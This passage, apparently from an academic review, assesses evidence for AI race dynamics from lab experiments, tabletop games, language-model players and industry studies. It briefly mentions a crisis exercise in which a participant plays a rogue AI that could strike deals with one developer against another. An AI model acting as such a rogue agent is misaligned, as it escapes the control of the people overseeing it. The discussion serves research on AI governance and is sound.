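Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with the four strategies above and the same copying rule as in Han's earlier work. They compared the model with the median rate of unsafe play in each of the three treatments. Because they chose the strategies after seeing the data, the model's agreement with those medians reflects calibration rather than validation.

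In this model, $\beta$ again measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. When $\beta = 2$, unsafe play drops almost to zero once the maximum risk exceeds 60 per cent, which is nothing like what participants did. The best fit instead has $\beta = 0.01$ and a mutation rate of 0.05. A player comparing itself with one that earns 50 points more then copies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.01 \times 50}} \approx 0.62.$$

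If payoffs had no effect, the probability would be 0.5. The fitted model differs from this case because a small bias adds up when many players copy one another. But a model with no selection, where payoffs don't matter, is the obvious baseline for judging the fit. It predicts that half of all choices will be unsafe in every treatment, because each strategy has a mirror image with SAFE and UNSAFE swapped.

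The average rates in the experiment were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. A model in which nobody responds to payoffs would miss two of these averages by only about six percentage points. The fitted model should be judged only by how much it improves on this. Most of the possible improvement is in the 10 per cent treatment, whose participants also differed most from those in the other treatments.

The mechanism in the model also could not have operated in the experiment, because each person played a single race and nobody could see which strategies did well and copy them in the next one. Participants might have brought habits learned elsewhere, but the payoffs of this game did not select those habits. Since none of the four strategies depends on race position, the model can't produce the effect in the paper's title. Domingos and Han say that the two copying strategies approximate more complicated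 behaviour that does depend on position. That may be a reasonable simplification for reproducing three medians, but it means the model's fit to them is not evidence about the effect of falling behind.

### Varying the competition

Every participant in this experiment had a rival, and every pair competed for the same prize, so the study can't show how people would have behaved with less competition. Domingos and Han list this among its limitations, yet they also conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but the experiment held competitive pressure constant.

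Giving each player 50 points no matter who finished first, and exposing both to the risk of a setback, would fix this. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player facing a safe rival in a nine-round race would still earn more by always playing unsafe (64.4 points instead of 59), so a race isn't needed to explain unsafe play at that level. At 60 or 90 per cent, always playing safe would earn the most. If unsafe play stayed near 56 per cent at those levels, the contest for the prize could not be the reason for it. If it fell sharply, the drop would measure the effect of the contest.

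Experiments on other kinds of contest have varied competition in this way. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, had people decide how many of 100 boxes to open. All but one contained a green chip, which helped to win a prize of 1,000 points. The other contained a red chip, which destroyed the player's green chips and cost 50 points. Some participants competed in pairs and others in groups of eight. In some contests, each green chip worked like a lottery ticket, while in others the person with the most green chips won. The table gives the average number of boxes people opened, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets:

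| | Two players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 36 (25) | 35 (38) |
| Most chips wins | 38 (45) | 51 (61) |

Adding players increased risk-taking only when the player with the most chips won, and making the contest more decisive increased it only when there were eight players. This is good evidence that competition can cause people to take more risk, because the experimenters changed the competition but not the boxes. It also fits the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that the danger of a race depends on how decisive a small lead is. But with two players, the number in many AI race models, making the contest more decisive had little effect, even though the equilibrium number of boxes rose from 25 to 45.

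Participants in this experiment learned nothing about their rivals' choices, so they can't have been reacting to those choices as people did in the experiment by Domingos and Han. A developer could likewise cut its testing because it expects close competition, even without knowing how much its rivals test.

Some experiments find no overall effect of competition on risk-taking. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not while they played a card game that measures risk-taking. Competition made people more physically aroused but did not make them take more or less risk on average. The researchers think competition sets off opposing motives, since a person can approach it as a challenge or see it as a threat. If so, some people could have become bolder and others more cautious, leaving the average about the same.

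The effect of competition can also depend on who is ahead. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, strengthened competition by cutting the profits of firms that were level with each other. These firms then invested more in research, while some firms that were not level invested less. Averaging over all the firms could make a strong effect look weak.

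### What happens in patent races

Economists have also run experiments on patent races, in which players spend money to reach a discovery before a rival. These experiments usually leave out safety, but they test another assumption of AI race models, which is that players change their effort according to the gap between them.

Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested Christopher Harris and John Vickers's well-known model of a race with several stages. Players who were level invested more near the end, as the model predicts, but this may have been because players generally invested more as they progressed. Most of the model's predictions about the gap between players failed. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into something like a monopoly. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only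 limited support.

Later work found a similar mismatch in races with no fixed end. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) tested games in which, in theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. Participants changed their strategies much less than the theory predicted, and in most treatments play drifted towards an entrenched leader. Participants in the AI race also responded little when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent. If people in general respond weakly to the details of their incentives, a race model's sharp thresholds will predict behaviour poorly even when the model describes the incentives correctly.

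An earlier version, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2006), found that investment was highest when rivals were close. The researchers thought this was "largely unrelated to rivalry concerns", although it resembles the pressure that race models describe. They could explain it with a quantal response model, in which people sometimes choose worse options, but do so less often when they would lose more by it. If an investigator found that AI developers hurried when they were level, they would likewise need to check whether such mistakes would produce the same pattern before taking it as proof of a race model.

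In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assigned the starting positions, which avoided one weakness of the AI race experiment. Players who were level put in the most effort, leaders put in less, and followers put in the least. Falling behind could still make people race harder in a game with different incentives. Effort in a patent race costs money, so a player with little chance of winning has a reason to hold back. In the game by Domingos and Han, playing unsafe brings in more money each round and the loser can't suffer a setback, so a player who has fallen behind has a reason to keep playing unsafe. Whether a lagging AI developer will give up or cut corners probably depends on which of these situations it is in.

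People may also compete harder than their payoffs justify. According to Sheremeta (2013), participants in contests and all-pay auctions, where everyone pays their bid whether or not they win, bid significantly more than the equilibrium amount, but in tournaments that rank people by output, average effort is close to the equilibrium level. If AI developers overbid, a method like Gan's, which infers the strength of the contest from their behaviour, would overestimate what they gain by being first.

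### From participants to companies

An experimenter creates the supposed causes of people's behavior and can measure how they behave. An investigator studying an AI company has to establish how the company behaves, whether those causes are present, and whether the company would respond to them as the participants did.

The stakes are the most obvious difference. Participants in the AI race could win £2 and lose only what they had just earned in the game. A company might take much more care with billions of dollars, and its executives can spend weeks on a decision that a participant had to make within two minutes. Companies might therefore come closer to equilibrium behaviour than individuals do.

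If small stakes and quick decisions explain why participants ignored the difference between 60 and 90 per cent, the failed prediction about risk is weaker evidence against race models. But the same conditions might also explain why participants copied their rivals. A defender of race models can't dismiss the first result as an artefact of the laboratory and cite the second as evidence about companies without a reason to think the second is more likely to hold outside the laboratory.

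The failure arguably matters because race models are meant to apply to any players with certain payoffs. The experiment gave people those payoffs, showed them their current risk and tested whether they understood the rules. Real developers have to guess at most of this. If people don't respond to a large change in risk when they can see it on screen, it seems optimistic to expect companies to respond precisely to a risk that nobody can measure.

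A more important difference than the size of the prize is that participants could see every choice their rival made, while a company may see only an early launch and have to guess whether the rival was careless or just good at its job. Companies could be less inclined than participants to copy unsafe behaviour, because they see less of it, or more inclined, if they assume the worst about each other. The experiment can't determine which, but a version that showed players only their rival's position at the end of the race would help.

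The buttons were also labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. Some participants may have pressed SAFE because it sounded like the right thing to do, which would help explain why participants chose it 36 per cent of the time even when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and SAFE paid less. Others may have pressed UNSAFE because they were playing a game and nobody could get hurt. Inside a company, the labels may not come up, because people can describe a shorter test as more efficient.

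Above all, a setback in the experiment harmed only the person who took the risk. That resembles a failed product launch more than the shared catastrophe in the models by Armstrong, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan. People may behave differently when their risks endanger others. Research on competition and dishonesty is closer to this case. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition*, a study of people competing in teams, cites an experiment in which a medium level of competition was more likely to lead to unethical behaviour, and says the reason is not clearly understood. If carelessness in AI development followed the same pattern, slightly reducing very intense competition could increase carelessness.

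Researchers could make the AI race experiment more like the real case by letting a setback destroy money meant for a charity or for both players. They could also have small groups decide together, as companies do, and recruit people who have worked on product launches. Most importantly, they would need to vary the number of rivals and the size of the prize while keeping the risk the same. If unsafe play rose with competition in all of these versions, that would be good evidence for the kind of stable capacity Cartwright asks for, and it would be reasonable to look for the same pressure inside a company. However, Spadoni and Potters found such an effect in only one of their two comparisons between small and large groups, so it may not hold everywhere.

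## Role-playing exercises and language-model players

Participants in Domingos and Han's experiment could only press one of two buttons, whereas the head of an AI company can lobby a government, poach a rival's staff or propose a treaty. Role-playing exercises let people try such moves, but the organisers give up most of an experimenter's control. Other researchers have kept the two-button game and replaced the people with language models, which can play the race hundreds of times.

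### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It normally has four teams, two playing governments (usually the United States and China) and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

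Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the other teams' moves, and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. A team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether that AI is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

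*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The evidence is mainly what three facilitators remembered, and they also helped design the game and write the paper. They had written records of only 17 games. A fourth author gave each facilitator the records of their own games, and each then answered three broad questions, including which storylines and strategies recurred. The three facilitators then sorted their answers into groups.

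### What the players did

Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but put off their own safety work until late in the game or tried to get governments to pay for it. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator nearly always asked whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team waited, although many players knew the risks well. Some groups paused before reaching that level, and their games often ended better.

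If about 40 teams had faced the choice independently, a true rate of delay above 7 per cent would probably have produced at least one delay. So if the facilitators remember correctly that no team delayed, the exercises are good evidence about how people play this game.

Players also did things that most race models leave out. Teams stole each other's research, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The Chinese government and its company effectively acted as one player. American companies bargained with their government for favourable rules and often hid things from it. In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

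Some of these moves could change a model's predictions. In Armstrong's model, a long lead makes the leader more careful. But if the laggard can steal the leader's work or attack its data centres, slowing down for safety also gives the laggard more time to strike, so a long lead might not have that effect. The games don't show that this would happen, but they give modellers a reason to add theft and sabotage to a race model and check which results still hold. In Ylikoski and Aydinonat's terms, the games add to the menu of possible explanations.

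### How much the designers put in

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. The rules therefore partly explain why companies usually outpaced governments. Similarly, an American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts. Full nationalisation was rare in the United States mostly because of what the facilitators believed about American politics.

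The refusal to delay is more informative because players were free to choose, but the game may have encouraged it. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited had no later turn in which to benefit. A real company would still be operating after postponing a launch by six months. Facilitators could check whether this matters by ending the game at a random time, as Domingos and Han did.

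The choice of players is also a problem, though it is hard to say in which direction it biases the results. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Such people might be more cautious than real executives, which would make their refusal to delay more striking. But they were playing roles, and someone who believes that AI companies race will make a company race when asked to play one. Some players probably got that belief from the same arguments that race models formalise, in which case their choices in the game reflect the belief and do not test it. The facilitators also doubted some of the acting; even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

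Phrases such as "in quite a few games" are unreliable as frequencies when they rest on memory, since a last-minute cyberattack is easier to remember than a dull turn. The games also can't show that rivalry caused the haste, because every game had rivals and the facilitators never compared close races with uneven ones. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but validation in the sense used for agent-based models would require comparing the game with outside evidence.

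### Advisers to one side

RAND runs shorter exercises in which every player advises the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

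The exercise scripted China's decision, so it can't show how two rivals react to each other. It does show what the advisers disagreed about. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

These are the same two considerations that Abraham and colleagues put into their formal model, as the extra value of being first, $A - B$, and the added risk, $c$. This is modest evidence that their model represents the policy debate well. It is weaker evidence that these beliefs determined the advice, because an adviser who already wanted to confront China might have found a lasting advantage easier to believe in. RAND could investigate this by telling a random half of the groups that intelligence agencies expect the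 advantage to last, and telling the other half that the agencies expect it to fade. Six groups would be too few, but Rich Girven reports that RAND's team ran 52 exercises across nine scenarios in a year, so it could probably get enough groups by repeating one scenario.

In other exercises the AI is a threat in its own right. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which players sit on a simulated committee of the National Security Council. A participant's essay, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a game for about a dozen people in which the writer played a rogue AI. Most race models include a rogue AI only as a probability of disaster, so they can't represent one that makes a deal with one developer against another.

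### Can a language model follow the race?

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the experimental race. They compared the human participants with seven models, two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself. Before every move, the prompt gave the round number, the maximum risk, and both players' positions and most recent moves.

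A language model can answer "UNSAFE" without understanding the game, so the researchers set out four levels of checks. The first tests whether the program that runs the race applies the rules correctly. The second tests whether the model can recall the rules, keep track of the race and work out payoffs. The third tests whether its choices stay the same when the wording changes but the game does not. The fourth, done only after the others, compares the model's sequences of moves with those of people.

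To test comprehension, they wrote 41 questions and asked them in several versions, such as a paraphrase or one that included the result of the calculation. This produced 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Looking up the points for one round | 100 |
| Recalling a rule | 97 |
| Scoring a finished race | 53 |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37 |
| Updating the state after a move | 22 |
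| Calculating an expected payoff | 17 |

All of these answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. They show that a model can recite the rules without being able to apply them, but they do not show whether Claude Opus 5, for example, has the same weakness. By the study's own standard, the seven models therefore still need a comprehension test. The poor score on expected payoffs is probably the most worrying for this kind of experiment, because the prompt tells players where they are in the race but they have to work out what a risky move is worth.

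Small changes in presentation also affected Qwen's choices. The researchers told the same race as eight different stories and replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed Qwen's behaviour by up to 34 percentage points from a plain version when P meant safe, but the story made no difference when Q meant safe. The letters' meanings changed between repetitions of the experiment, so other differences between repetitions might have contributed. But Qwen correctly answered only 12.5 per cent of the questions about updating the race in this test, so it is hard to believe that it was carefully weighing the payoffs.

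### The same average from different rules

The seven models differed widely in how often they played unsafe. To see what their choices depended on, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race. They then measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The table shows three of the five for people and six of the models:

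| Player | Unsafe moves in first five rounds, % | Weight of rival's last move, % | Weight of gap between players, % | Weight of maximum risk, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 48 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 | 7 | 33 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | 43 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 51 | 4 | 14 |
| GPT-5-nano | 17 | 4 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 15 | 23 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 | 7 | 13 | 40 |

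GPT-5.4-nano looks like a good substitute for people only if we compare averages, which are close both overall and within each treatment. At maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent, it played unsafe 58, 50 and 57 per cent of the time, while people did so 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time from the second round on. But the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next and one of the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did.

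An invented example shows why this matters. In one population, players choose UNSAFE 56 per cent of the time whatever their rival does. In the other, they choose it 63 per cent of the time after an unsafe move by the rival and 48 per cent of the time after a safe one, a difference about as large as the one in Domingos and Han's fullest regression. If $x$ is the long-run share of unsafe moves in the second population, then

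$$x = 0.63x + 0.48(1 - x),$$

which gives $x \approx 0.56$. The two populations have the same average. Now suppose a regulator forces one player in each race to be safe. The rival in the first population carries on at 56 per cent, while the rival in the second drops to 48 per cent. A model that matches the average could therefore be wrong about every policy that works by changing a rival's behaviour.

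The weights in the table are less reliable than they look. The statistical model was right about 54 per cent of the time for people and 53 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, on a measure where guessing scores 50, so the figures of 48 and 7 per cent are shares of very little predictive power. Whole sequences of moves are better evidence of a difference between people and language models. When the researchers grouped similar sequences from the first five rounds, they found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences matched none of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

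Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move mostly indicated the level of risk, and the weight of 43 per cent does not show that the model was reciprocating. Equilibrium theory predicts this sharp switch between the two levels, but people did not behave this way. A researcher who tested the theory on Claude Opus 5 alone might have concluded that the theory describes behaviour well on this point.

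Other similarities between people and language models follow from the rules of the race. Among people, winners made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers, and among the models, about 20 points more often. Players who chose by tossing coins would show the same pattern, because whoever is ahead in a two-player race has always made more unsafe moves.

### When the prompt matters more than the payoffs

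In some races, the prompt also described the company's executive on a six-step scale from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The increase was 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano, while changing the maximum risk never moved its average by more than about eight. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, hardly predicted how they played. A researcher can therefore make language models race or hold back by changing a short description, and a reader who sees only the results might attribute the behavior to the incentives.

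Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano's rate in two-player races was 54 per cent, but the study doesn't show that a third competitor caused the increase, because it had no two-player races that matched the larger ones. Adding players also changed the points for each round and made the prompt longer.

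Conclusions about regulation can also depend on the choice of language model. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a developer, a regulator and a user. In some games, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. This encouraged trust, strict regulation and safe development when GPT-4o played all three roles, but trust stayed low when Mistral Large did. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), which adds the media as a fourth player, notes that safe development required this kind of conditional trust in earlier evolutionary models. GPT-4o's result fits that finding better than Mistral Large's, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o is more like real users or companies.

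Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o sometimes departed from game theory because its training data describe how real users, regulators and developers behave. If so, its choices partly reflect what people have written about the AI industry. Experts in a role-playing game may also draw on such writing, so agreement between the two methods would be weaker evidence than it seems.

One partial remedy is to run the same simulation with and without language models. Dave and colleagues' main result held in both versions, but in their small comparison about evaluators' conflicts of interest, the effect on market concentration went in opposite directions. A result that changes in this way depends on how the simulated companies plan, so supporting it requires evidence about how real companies plan.

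### Putting the two methods together

Role-playing games can suggest a mechanism nobody had thought to model, and races between language models let a researcher change one thing and repeat the race many times. Theft would be a good subject for both methods. Researchers could add a third button to the experimental race that lets a player copy the leader's progress, and use language models to find confusing instructions cheaply. They would then need to run the race with human participants to learn whether the threat of theft makes people less careful.

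Designers of role-playing games could also randomly select half of the games and have the facilitator tell the team about to deploy that its rivals are years behind. A sample of 43 games would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent in the share of teams that delay. But no team has ever delayed, so even a few delays among teams with a long lead would be informative. If those teams also refused to wait, fear of being overtaken would be a poor explanation for the refusals so far.

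## Statistical tests of race models in other industries

Economists who want to know whether companies race have to work from records of what companies did, because they can't control what managers believe about their rivals' progress, as the facilitator of a role-playing game can with players. These records are much better for drug research, disk drives and car inspection than for AI development.

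The main difficulty is that rivals can move together without reacting to each other. If two drug companies both start spending heavily on the same disease, each may be afraid of losing to the other, or both may have read the same promising paper. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be what two similar companies spend and $z$ the size of an opportunity open to both. Each responds to the opportunity with strength $s$ and to its rival's spending with strength $r$:

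$$x_A = sz + r x_B, \qquad x_B = sz + r x_A.$$

Both companies then spend $sz/(1-r)$. Each spends $2z$ if they ignore each other ($r = 0$) and $s = 2$, but also if they react strongly to each other ($r = 0.5$) and $s = 1$, so an investigator can't tell which is true from their spending alone. The investigator needs something that directly affects only one company's spending. If B spends 10 more because of a windfall unrelated to the opportunity, A will spend 5 more if $r = 0.5$ and nothing more if $r = 0$.

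### Do drug companies race for patents?

Textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies trying to patent the same molecule. In the winner-takes-all version, research is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company has to speed up whenever its rival does, and in the extreme case the industry spends as much as the prize is worth.

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to invest?*, tested race models with confidential records from ten companies, five American and five European, that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years and showed spending on narrow programmes, such as research on ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. To measure opportunity, Cockburn and Henderson treated each year's 100 most cited life-science papers as news that might start a race.

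Cockburn explains the reasoning in his chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), a volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics. In a gold rush, everyone heads for the same river, and each nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the others. If drug companies were racing this way, their spending should rise together by more than new scientific findings could explain, and one company's success should make its rivals less productive.

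The data showed neither pattern. A company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on its spending the year before, and its sales of related drugs had a small effect. Cockburn reports no correlation with rivals' spending, while the original paper's abstract reports a weak one. A company whose rivals produced 10 per cent more important patents per dollar than average was about 2 per cent more productive than average, so rivals' discoveries seem to have helped it.

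A weak correlation doesn't prove that the companies ignored each other. Cockburn compares a company that starts well behind to a runner who sensibly gives up when an equally fast rival starts 20 metres ahead. If some companies speed up when a rival does and others give up, the average response could be close to zero even though all of them are reacting. Companies also kept funding fairly steady for three to five years at a time, so a comparison of spending in the same year could miss a slow reaction. Cockburn and Henderson accept that their results can't rule out strategic behaviour, because theory allows so many patterns.

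The study also covers only the discovery of drugs, and companies might race harder in clinical trials. Four drug companies helped to fund it, which matters because critics had accused the industry of wasteful duplication. Even so, the study is good evidence that the simplest race model doesn't fit the drug industry, which textbooks used as an example of it. Cockburn attributes the poor fit to drug research offering many prizes rather than one.

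### Who innovates in disk drives?

The disk drive industry suits a study of racing because it is easy to see which company is ahead. According to *Is AI like disk drives?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the maker of the drive with the highest storage density could take significant market share from its competitors.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more. He controlled for technological opportunity, limits on firms' access to finance, and turnover among firms. Turnover matters because laggards that fail to innovate may go out of business, which would make the surviving laggards look unusually inventive.

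The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many new entrants. Lerner points out that firms in those conditions may have less reason to watch particular rivals. The weaker pattern in these cases is the best sign that rivalry was involved, because a laggard that improved only by copying known techniques would have little reason to stop when it made drives for its own computers.

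The pattern is consistent with a race model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, but also with other models. In the model from Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), firms build up knowledge as they go, and the firm that is behind tries to catch up under some conditions. In Kassab and Xie's laboratory patent race, by contrast, followers put in the least effort.

Leaders may also hold back for reasons unrelated to having rivals. Mitsuru Igami studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and estimated that at least 51 per cent of established firms' lag behind new entrants in innovating came from reluctance to take sales from their own older products. Established firms aren't always the leaders, so this doesn't fully account for Lerner's result. But some laggards may have innovated more simply because they had fewer existing sales to lose.

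None of this shows that trailing firms were less careful. Showing that would require data on whether they cut reliability testing, or whether their drives failed more often while they were catching up.

### Competition among emissions testers

The most relevant study for AI examines garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. The state requires regular tests and licenses private businesses to carry them out at a price it sets, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract customers by illegally passing cars that should fail. This is profitable because drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and repairs are worth far more than the test.

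*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Facilities had an average of 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles. After controlling for each car's mileage, age, make and model, and for neighbourhood and year, the study found that the pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Because 93 per cent of cars passed, that increase amounts to about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The study estimates that, without nearby rivals, at least 39,000 of the passes would have been failures.

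Busy streets differ from quiet ones in many ways, so a link between density and pass rates could have other causes. The study therefore compares groups that should respond differently if competition is the cause. The table gives the change in the pass rate for each additional rival, adding the study's coefficients together where necessary:

| Comparison | Change per extra rival, percentage points |
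|---|---|
| Facilities open to the public | +0.088 |
| Facilities that test only their own fleet | −0.820 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | −0.003 |
| Established facilities | +0.073 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | −0.062 |

Fleet facilities belong to organisations such as police departments and electricity companies and have no customers to lose. If their pass rates had also risen with density, competition would have been an unlikely explanation. Bennett and colleagues reasonably take the absence of a rise as support for their account, but the comparison is less clean than they imply. On their account, density should have almost no effect on fleet pass rates, but the estimated fall looks too large to be chance. Something other than competition, perhaps harder use in cities, seems to link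 density to the condition of fleet vehicles, and it might affect private cars too.

The comparison by model year gives evidence of how garages cheated. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 pass with two checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes works better on the older cars. The effect of rivals appears only among the older cars. However, the regression compares all the older cars with all the newer ones, and age could matter for other reasons. Comparing just the 2000 and 2001 models would have been more convincing.

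Luxury-car owners are less likely to switch garages, and the effect of competition was not distinguishable from zero for their cars. This fits the idea that garages were lenient in order to keep customers.

Bennett and colleagues also claim that new facilities lead a "race to the bottom". New facilities responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did, but with no rivals nearby, their pass rate was 0.96 points lower. On these estimates, new facilities are more lenient only when they have at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, as about 6 per cent of all facilities do.

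The researchers observed pass rates, not fraud, and say they can't treat the result as definitely causal, because garages choose where to open. An owner willing to cheat might prefer a crowded street, for example. But any other explanation would have to account for why the effect appears only in older, ordinary cars at public garages. There is separate evidence that testers manipulate results. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

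*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. This is compatible with competition lowering standards in other settings, since it can reward leniency when customers want it and punish carelessness when an accident would lose a firm business. A race model has to specify which of these situations AI developers are in.

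### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, proposed a model in which two countries' levels of arms, $x$ and $y$, change over time as follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

The terms with $k$ and $l$ represent each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms with $a$ and $b$ represent fatigue, the restraining effect of a country's own arms, and $g$ and $h$ represent standing grievances. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

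Richardson took the exponential growth in military spending before the First World War as support for his model. But as Smith explains, the same growth could come from each country's own arms industry, or from both countries responding to a third. If two countries start with equal arms and no grievances, and $k$ and $l$ are 0.3 a year and $a$ and $b$ are 0.1, each country's arms grow at 20 per cent a year. Now suppose the countries ignore each other, so $k$ and $l$ are zero, but domestic lobbies make each arsenal grow in proportion to its size, so $a$ and $b$ are −0.2. Each country's arms still grow at 20 per cent a year. The two cases produce identical figures unless something disturbs only one of the countries.

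Later tests did not support Richardson's model either. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of countries or alliances commonly described as being in arms races. In most pairs, the two sides' spending was statistically independent, and in the rest it was related but not in the way Richardson's equations describe.

That result counts against the equations, but it doesn't show that most of these rivals ignored each other. A country that correctly expects its rival to build more ships may build its own first. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) includes expectations among the problems with such tests. Smith adds that every test depends on choices about how to measure arms, how long a reaction takes and which exchange rate to use. A test may fail because of one of those choices, and a researcher who wants the model to succeed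 can keep changing them until it does.

India and Pakistan were a partial exception. Smith reports evidence that their military budgets responded to each other in a fairly stable way from 1962 to 1997, but this pattern seems to have ended at about the time both became nuclear powers. On Woodward's account, the equations could still help to explain the earlier period, since a generalisation need only hold under some range of conditions to be explanatory.

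Arms-race researchers struggled mainly because they often had little data beyond two series of yearly spending. Cockburn and Henderson had a separate measure of scientific opportunity and many programmes to compare. Bennett and colleagues had data on garages with no customers to lose, and could use a rule that made cheating easier on some cars. Documents can also provide direct evidence of reaction to rivals, which a graph of naval budgets can't. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a written policy of keeping a navy as large as the next two combined.

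### What a test on AI developers would need

To run similar tests on AI developers, an investigator would need at least four kinds of record:

- Safety spending, dated by month and including staff and computing power. Yearly totals would not show whether a cut came before or after a rival's launch. Developers would also have to count the same things as safety work, just as Cockburn and Henderson had to make companies' overheads comparable.
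- Testing time for each release, with the length originally planned. The investigator would have to allow for how much the new system differed from the last one, since a minor update needs less testing, much as Bennett and colleagues allowed for a car's age and mileage.
- The lead that managers believed they had when they made the decision. Benchmark scores published later are a poor substitute, because a developer can hurry out of fear of a rival that turns out to be far behind.
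- An outside shock to competition, meaning an event that speeds up or delays one developer without changing the technology, demand or rules for the others. A court order against a single company might qualify, if the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

A comparison like the one with fleet garages would also help, because developers use some systems only internally, where there are no customers to win. If a rival's launch shortened tests of public releases but not of internal systems, competition for customers would be a likely reason. If it shortened both, competition for customers would be a less likely explanation, though the developer might still be racing, because internal systems can speed up its research.

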